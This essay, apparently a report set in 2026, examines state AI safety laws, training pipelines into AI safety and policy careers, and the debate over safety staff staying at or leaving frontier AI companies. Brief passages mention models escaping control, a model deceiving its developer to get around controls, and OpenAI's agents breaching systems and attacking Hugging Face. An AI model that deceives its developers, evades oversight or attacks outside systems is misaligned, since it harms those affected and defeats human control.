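The more radical campaigners see the state laws as paperwork. SB 53 requires a large AI company to publish and follow a framework for handling test results that suggest a new model could escape human control, but the company writes the framework itself. If the framework allows senior managers to accept that risk, they can release the model. If the company breaks its own rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to this requirement.

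The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the law did not prevent this.

The reporting rules also have gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. July's breach at OpenAI hurt nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether its agents' behaviour met the second definition. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and reporting an escape afterwards doesn't prevent it.

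The critics are right on the narrow point, but their case is weaker if they think SB 1047 would have been very different in practice. Under that bill, developers would also have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and by August 2024 the bill gave the attorney general limited power to intervene before harm occurred. A court could still have enforced the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

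Supporters reply that before a stricter law can halt a dangerous project, the government has to know which companies to watch and what they are building, and have staff who can understand that information. *California SB 53* (2025) makes this argument in its findings, which describe reporting as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to threatening capabilities. The findings also state that further legislation may be necessary.

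State laws have created powers that did not exist in 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to give California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI. Enforcing the ban that Ban RSI wants would require this kind of information, but in much more detail and from someone other than the company. New York's new office can write rules, and Illinois will have auditors.

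So far, the later laws offer only partial support for the idea that weak rules lead to strong ones. New York shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois brought back audits within months of New York dropping them. But no state has revived the duty to hold back a dangerous model, and New York removed that duty from a bill that had already passed. California's template helped other states legislate quickly, but it also gave Hochul weaker terms to insist on.

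The audits have a similar limit. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company follows its own standards, not whether those standards are good enough. They could still catch a company that ignores its published plan, which outsiders can't easily do now.

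## Careers in policy, research and outreach, and the dispute over working at AI companies

The new state laws will need auditors, lawyers and officials who understand frontier AI, and the AI safety movement has spent years preparing people for such jobs. One training organisation alone has taught over 10,000 people, about ten times the highest estimate for PauseAI's largest march. People usually start with an introductory course, then join a local group and complete a fellowship before getting a paid job. Many of those jobs are at the companies that build the most powerful models, and several resignations in autumn 2026 made an old dispute about working there public.

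### From a first course to a first job

Many people start with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism that advises people on how to do good with the roughly 80,000 hours of a working life. It runs a job board, sends a weekly newsletter, gives one-to-one advice and publishes career guides, including one on AI governance and policy.

The next step is usually a course. According to Impactpool's *BlueDot Impact*, the organization began in 2021, when a few people in Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find any courses or career paths. They started reading groups, which grew into a course with 400 participants in 2022. BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has now trained more than 10,000 in total. It has raised $71 million, or about $7,000 per person trained, though some of that money pays for grants and expansion.

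Most students begin with a course on where AI is heading and then specialise. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. The technical course is partly for engineers who find the field academic and hard to enter from industry, and partly for recent graduates who, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, "just don't know what the jobs are yet."

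After the course ends, people can join a local group. Many groups are at universities, where members read papers together and hear about openings. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps of about 20 people, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a local group's events. According to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*, two of its autumn 2026 camps covered technical work and two covered governance and strategy, and each lasted about nine days. Participants paid for their own travel, with some help for those who couldn't afford it.

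Fellowships are much harder to get into. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. For the autumn 2026 programme, applicants first filled in a form that took an hour or two. They then went through coding tests, work tests, writing reviews and interviews, depending on the track. MATS closed applications on 7 June and told applicants the result in late July or August.

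The programme lasts ten weeks. Each fellow gets a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing power, and free housing and food, according to MATS. The stipends and computing alone come to about $5.2 million for a cohort of 120. Fellows can then apply to continue their research in an extension phase, and MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who do.

The Horizon Fellowship is the best-known equivalent in American policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows to spend one or two years in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. Fellows first do ten weeks of part-time online training, and Horizon helps them find a host. The careers service at Rutgers lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. According to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a class has 27 fellows.

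Horizon also offers ways to find out whether policy suits someone that require less commitment. In August 2026 it held a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised it to students and alumni. Horizon's nine-month online Career Accelerator provides mentoring and training in how Congress, agencies and think tanks work. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), an advertisement and so likely to feature successful participants, quotes one who had expected the move into policy to take years but made it within months.

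### What the work is like

Safety researchers try to predict what AI systems will do and to make them behave better. Fellows at MATS can choose interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or evaluations (testing what it can and will do). Others work on cybersecurity or the mathematical theory of agents. Most technical research requires strong programming, and some requires a lot of mathematics.

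A researcher can expect to publish a paper within about a year. MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations in total, or about 80 each. More than 500 people have been through the programme, so many must have shared a paper or finished without one. Citations are also a poor measure of whether any model became safer. A company might adopt a method years later, or try it and drop it without telling anyone.

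Policy staff read bills, brief their employers before meetings and suggest questions for hearings. They need to write short, clear memos, understand procedure and get on with people who disagree with them. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon's recruiters value "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials" and have taken on engineers and data scientists. A technical fellow may spend much of the week on subjects other than AI. The 2026 fellows listed in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* advise congressional offices on data privacy, export controls and energy as well as AI.

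There were only 15 of them, which together with a Horizon class of 27 makes 42 places, while thousands of people take an introductory course each year. Other routes include the research visits and courses run by GovAI, a research centre that began in Oxford. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among its alumni's destinations. The results of a policy worker's effort are usually small and anonymous, perhaps a changed definition in a bill, and someone else can remove them months later, as the late amendments to the state laws showed.

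Outreach has the fewest salaried posts but is the easiest to enter, since anyone can post a video. Jeffrey Ladish moved into it from technical work. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he decided a couple of years later that the field had plenty of such research but too few people to explain it. He practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and learned that terms like "mesa-optimizers" meant nothing to them and that saying "I think we might all die" worked much better.

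Outreach takes the skills of a journalist or a teacher, and knowing an audience matters as much as knowing the subject. Janet Oganah, a creator in the Frame Fellowship, mostly discusses AI through work and jobs. About 70% of her viewers are women, and many would probably never watch an AI researcher. The view counts she sees within hours of posting don't show whether any of those viewers changed their minds.

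### From applications to jobs

BlueDot's own figures allow a rough calculation of how many applicants end up in relevant work. A recruitment advertisement on Jack & Jill asked for someone to handle "hundreds of applications weekly" and to expand the courses from 3,000 participants a year to over 10,000. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. If "hundreds" means 300, and everyone who starts a course finishes it, a year at the old size looks like this:

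| Stage | People | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications (300 a week) | 15,600 | 100% |
| Course participants | 3,000 | 19% |
| In "impactful roles" within six months | 750 | 5% |
| Of those, people who needed the course to get there (if half did) | 375 | 2% |

The last row matters most to a donor, but it is a guess. Some participants already work at an AI company or a ministry when they enrol, and some would have found a job anyway. A fair test would compare, a year later, people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one.

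The 25% also looks high given BlueDot's own claim that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 alumni is 2,500, which would be most of that workforce. The rate may apply only to some courses, or "impactful role" may cover much more than AI safety, since BlueDot has also taught biosecurity. BlueDot's more specific claim, that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, is easier to believe.

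MATS selects more strictly and reports better results. It says that 75% of people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In a call for applicants, it put the figure at 80% for those who finished before 2025, and said that 10% of them had co-founded AI safety startups. The rate is slightly lower when the latest graduates are included, perhaps because they need more time or face more competition.

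Surveys of alumni can mislead, because people with good news are more likely to reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports replies from 72 alumni, 46% of those in the first four cohorts. About 56 of them (78%) described their current work as alignment research. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked in the field, the true rate across all 157 was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. It was probably near the upper half of that range, since people in a small field are easy to trace and MATS's later figures are similar. But even a perfect count wouldn't show how many of these people, chosen for their talent, would have done the same work without MATS.

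Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Here too, some alumni might have found such jobs without Horizon's help, but that is less likely because an engineer without contacts in Washington would find it hard to get into a Senate office alone.

### People who can't get such jobs

Selective programmes reject most applicants, and applying to many of them helps only to a limited extent. Someone with a 5% chance at each of ten programmes has a 60% chance of being rejected by all ten, if the results are independent. They usually aren't, because the same gap in a CV counts against a person every time, so the real chance of ten rejections is higher.

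BlueDot gives grants to people who want to change careers or start a project, which helps those who have an idea but no employer. Others keep their jobs and donate or volunteer, for instance by writing to representatives with PauseAI or ControlAI. A nurse or an accountant may well do more good this way than by spending two years retraining for a job that many others want. A cybersecurity engineer has an easier choice, because AI companies and evaluators need ordinary security work, which doesn't require a safety fellowship.

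Advice to find a career in AI safety can therefore make things worse for people who are already frightened, because they apply in the hope of helping and most are rejected. Short timelines add to the pressure, since someone who expects superintelligence in three years can't comfortably treat a failed application as practice for the next one.

Working at an AI company doesn't end people's fear of AI either. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that many of his former colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a little later, told TIME of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on their own work. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted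 in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said that many in the industry now talk of "crunchtime" and "endgame". People who believe these are the last few years that matter have an obvious reason to work without taking time off.

These accounts come from people who left, and they describe fear and fatalism more than burnout, so we can't tell from them how common either is. Nobody seems to have good figures. Protest groups discuss the problem more openly. Stop AI began looking after fellow activists only after a founder broke down, and employers and training programmes could learn from that before they have a crisis of their own. For example, a 25-hour course on why everyone might die could spend one of those hours on how to cope with that possibility.

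### Whether funders shape the field

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. The money created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic.

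Critics say that a few people's opinions therefore decide which careers exist. For example, BlueDot, which runs courses, has raised more than a hundred times what the protest group PauseAI and its chapters spent in their first three years. Donors may have good reasons for preferring courses to marches, but a newcomer who finds ten courses and one struggling protest group will naturally conclude that courses are how serious people respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, sees a risk that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much, but he rejects the idea that they raise the alarm to help the companies.

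Joe Carlsmith's career shows how close the institutions are. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation, now called Coefficient Giving. He joined and later led a team there that investigated the beliefs behind the organisation's spending on AI, which one early phrase summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

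His account of the team also contains the best reply to the critics. The team aimed, among other things, to publish its reasoning in enough detail that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff could either be persuaded or show them where they were wrong. Anyone can criticize a published argument, whoever paid for it. But criticism takes time, and the people best able to spend months on it often depend on the same donors.

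Shares in an AI company create a more direct conflict of interest. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader cared whether Carlsmith accepted equity because he might later hold a role where people needed to trust his independence. Another point in the thread was that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Both points are true, but outsiders can check whether someone owns shares much more easily than whether a warning was as strong as it should have been.

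### Whether placed staff bias government

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, objects to Horizon's fellows working on policies in which their funders have an interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he says the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calls this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that the fellowship doesn't exist to pursue particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for ideological alignment.

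Stretton's wording blurs the AI industry with the philanthropies that fund Horizon. Longterm Wiki traces $2.9 million of Horizon's money to Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The industry's main lobbyists oppose much of what these philanthropies support, though Moskovitz's early stake in Anthropic gives the objection some merit. Outside funding for congressional staff is also an old practice. Scientific societies have paid for fellows since the 1970s because congressional offices can't afford many experts.

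Horizon's reply is weaker than it sounds, because a programme that refuses to screen for opinions can still get applicants who mostly hold the same ones, especially if many hear of it through effective altruism. Horizon's workshop with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation suggests that it is trying to recruit more widely. Fellows could also stay out of decisions that affect a funder's investments, and disclose who pays them whenever they advise on an AI bill, so that members of Congress can take that into account.

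### Whether safety training supplies AI companies

Several programmes openly prepare people for jobs at AI companies. MATS has mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and BlueDot advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community. Someone who takes a course because they worry that AI might kill everyone can therefore end up working for a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

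Critics think safety researchers who join AI companies help those companies even when they do only safety work. A model that follows instructions is a better product, and a respected safety team attracts other staff. Fortune (2024) made the point about hiring after Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, moved to Anthropic. It said that engineers who worry about being blamed for harmful AI may avoid a company they think reckless, and that Anthropic had gained most from this. If safety researchers make it easier to hire the people who make models more powerful, they undo some of the benefit of their own work.

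People who defend working at AI companies usually argue that the companies will build advanced AI whether or not safety-minded people join, so it is better to have someone there who knows what could go wrong. Some tests also need access to unreleased models, which few outsiders have. These are reasonable arguments for taking some jobs, but they don't settle how many of a training programme's graduates should take them. Safety staff may also do harm if the reputation they give a company helps it recruit engineers to work on capabilities. One way to estimate this harm would be to ask such engineers at Anthropic whether they would have joined without its reputation for safety, preferably after they had left and had no reason to flatter it.

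### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate, spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining research, not safety. Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, gives the model much of its ability. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

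He called this "a hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take. He argued that trying to solve alignment as fast as possible would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option, and he thought there was one. Recent accidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, had made American companies more willing to agree on a slower pace. Preventing a global race might still require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

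Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions," but he didn't tell everyone to quit. In November, Raemon similarly asked Anthropic's employees to argue with their leaders. Two colleagues supported Coxon publicly but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." His estimate of a more than 10% chance of this within a decade brought PauseAI a rush of supporters. Nolan reported that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

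Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described how public attention to AI risk then surged, helped by calls from company heads for a slowdown. Earlier resignations of this kind had much less effect. Nolan thought this one had more because people still inside the company had confirmed the claims.

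Benton explained his departure two weeks after leaving, when he was about to join METR, the independent evaluator. He wrote that safety researchers at AI companies feel caught between stepping aside for less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. He thinks the political will to restrain AI won't appear while the public can't see what happens inside the companies, and that an outside evaluator can help the public see it. He wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet them. METR still relies partly on the companies' cooperation, as its study for Anthropic showed.

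David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his departure in The Atlantic on 3 October, arguing that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that the errors were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next."

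Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. A week later, Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If he is right, new procedures alone won't be enough, because a company in a hurry will find ways around them.

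### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who had signed both open statements of 2023, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and "the ones who trained on my work." He described how he used to dismiss colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning and said ChatGPT's release had made it impossible to sustain. He asked his readers to check whether they were reasoning the same way.

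His main argument is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't accept that an American company has to reach recursive self-improvement before China or its rivals, because he thinks the evidence shows that none of them is ready to build such AI safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He pointed out that Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council the week before that "we have a choice in front of us," and said the companies' leaders weren't acting as if they believed it.

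Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue," above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Those who leave could work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This makes his advice more practical than an appeal to conscience alone, but he is also recruiting. Sceptics doubt that his design will work as well as he hopes, or that a nonprofit can keep up with companies that spend vastly more.

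### Why safety staff stay

People who stay mostly argue that if they left, the company would replace them with someone less worried, or with nobody, and continue. Some at Anthropic apply this argument to the whole company. They say many competitors don't want to slow down at all and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal, which would even help them recruit ambitious researchers. On this view, a leading company that cares about safety can develop cheap safety measures that others copy, and can show governments what to ask for.

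Carlsmith had a narrower reason. He was unsure of his decision and supports restraining AI capabilities, but he thought that helping decide how Claude should behave might be the most useful thing he could do. Few jobs outside an AI company offer similar work.

These arguments depend heavily on the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher prevents 10 units of harm a year and a replacement would prevent 7, so staying prevents 3. If her presence also causes 2 units of harm by helping the company hire and sell, the net gain is 1, and she should leave if she could prevent more than that elsewhere. If a replacement would prevent only 4, the net gain from staying is 4 and the answer probably changes. Someone like Coxon, whose work made models more powerful, prevents almost no harm in that job, so a worried pretraining researcher has a much weaker case for staying than Hubinger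 has.

Employees also have more leverage when they act together. A company can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but not several hundred. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. They could promise to leave together if their company crossed a stated line, such as starting a self-improving system without outside checks. A similar threat worked at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back. He returned within days. Those employees were defending their chief executive and, in many cases, valuable shares, so it would be harder to get as many to sign a threat that could cost them money.

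### What would settle the dispute

To support their case, people who stay at AI companies need examples of safety staff changing an important decision when doing so significantly hurt the company commercially. The one good candidate is OpenAI's decision at the end of September to shelve the launch of a new version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, which somebody inside had to write and run. A company may also have commercial reasons not to sell a model that misbehaves, so a stronger example would be shelving a model that customers wanted and that would probably have caused no trouble for months. Anthropic's record weakens their case, because it employs many of the field's best-known safety researchers, yet in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

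Those who leave need evidence that they achieve more outside. Coxon gained more publicity by resigning, at least for a few weeks, though this relied on confirmation from two people who had stayed. Benton's choice will look better if METR finds a danger that a company had missed or hidden, and the company then changes its plans. Bengio's will look better if LawZero produces a system that governments or companies use.

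Robinson's departure allows an unusually clear test of whether safety staff make a difference, because his work was public. Independent reviewers could compare OpenAI's next few safety reports with the 12 he led by counting the problems that each report missed and outsiders later found. If the new reports are just as good, he made little difference and lost nothing by leaving. If they are clearly worse, safety staff matter more than Bengio suggests in his letter, and OpenAI was wrong to keep up a pace that drove him to leave.
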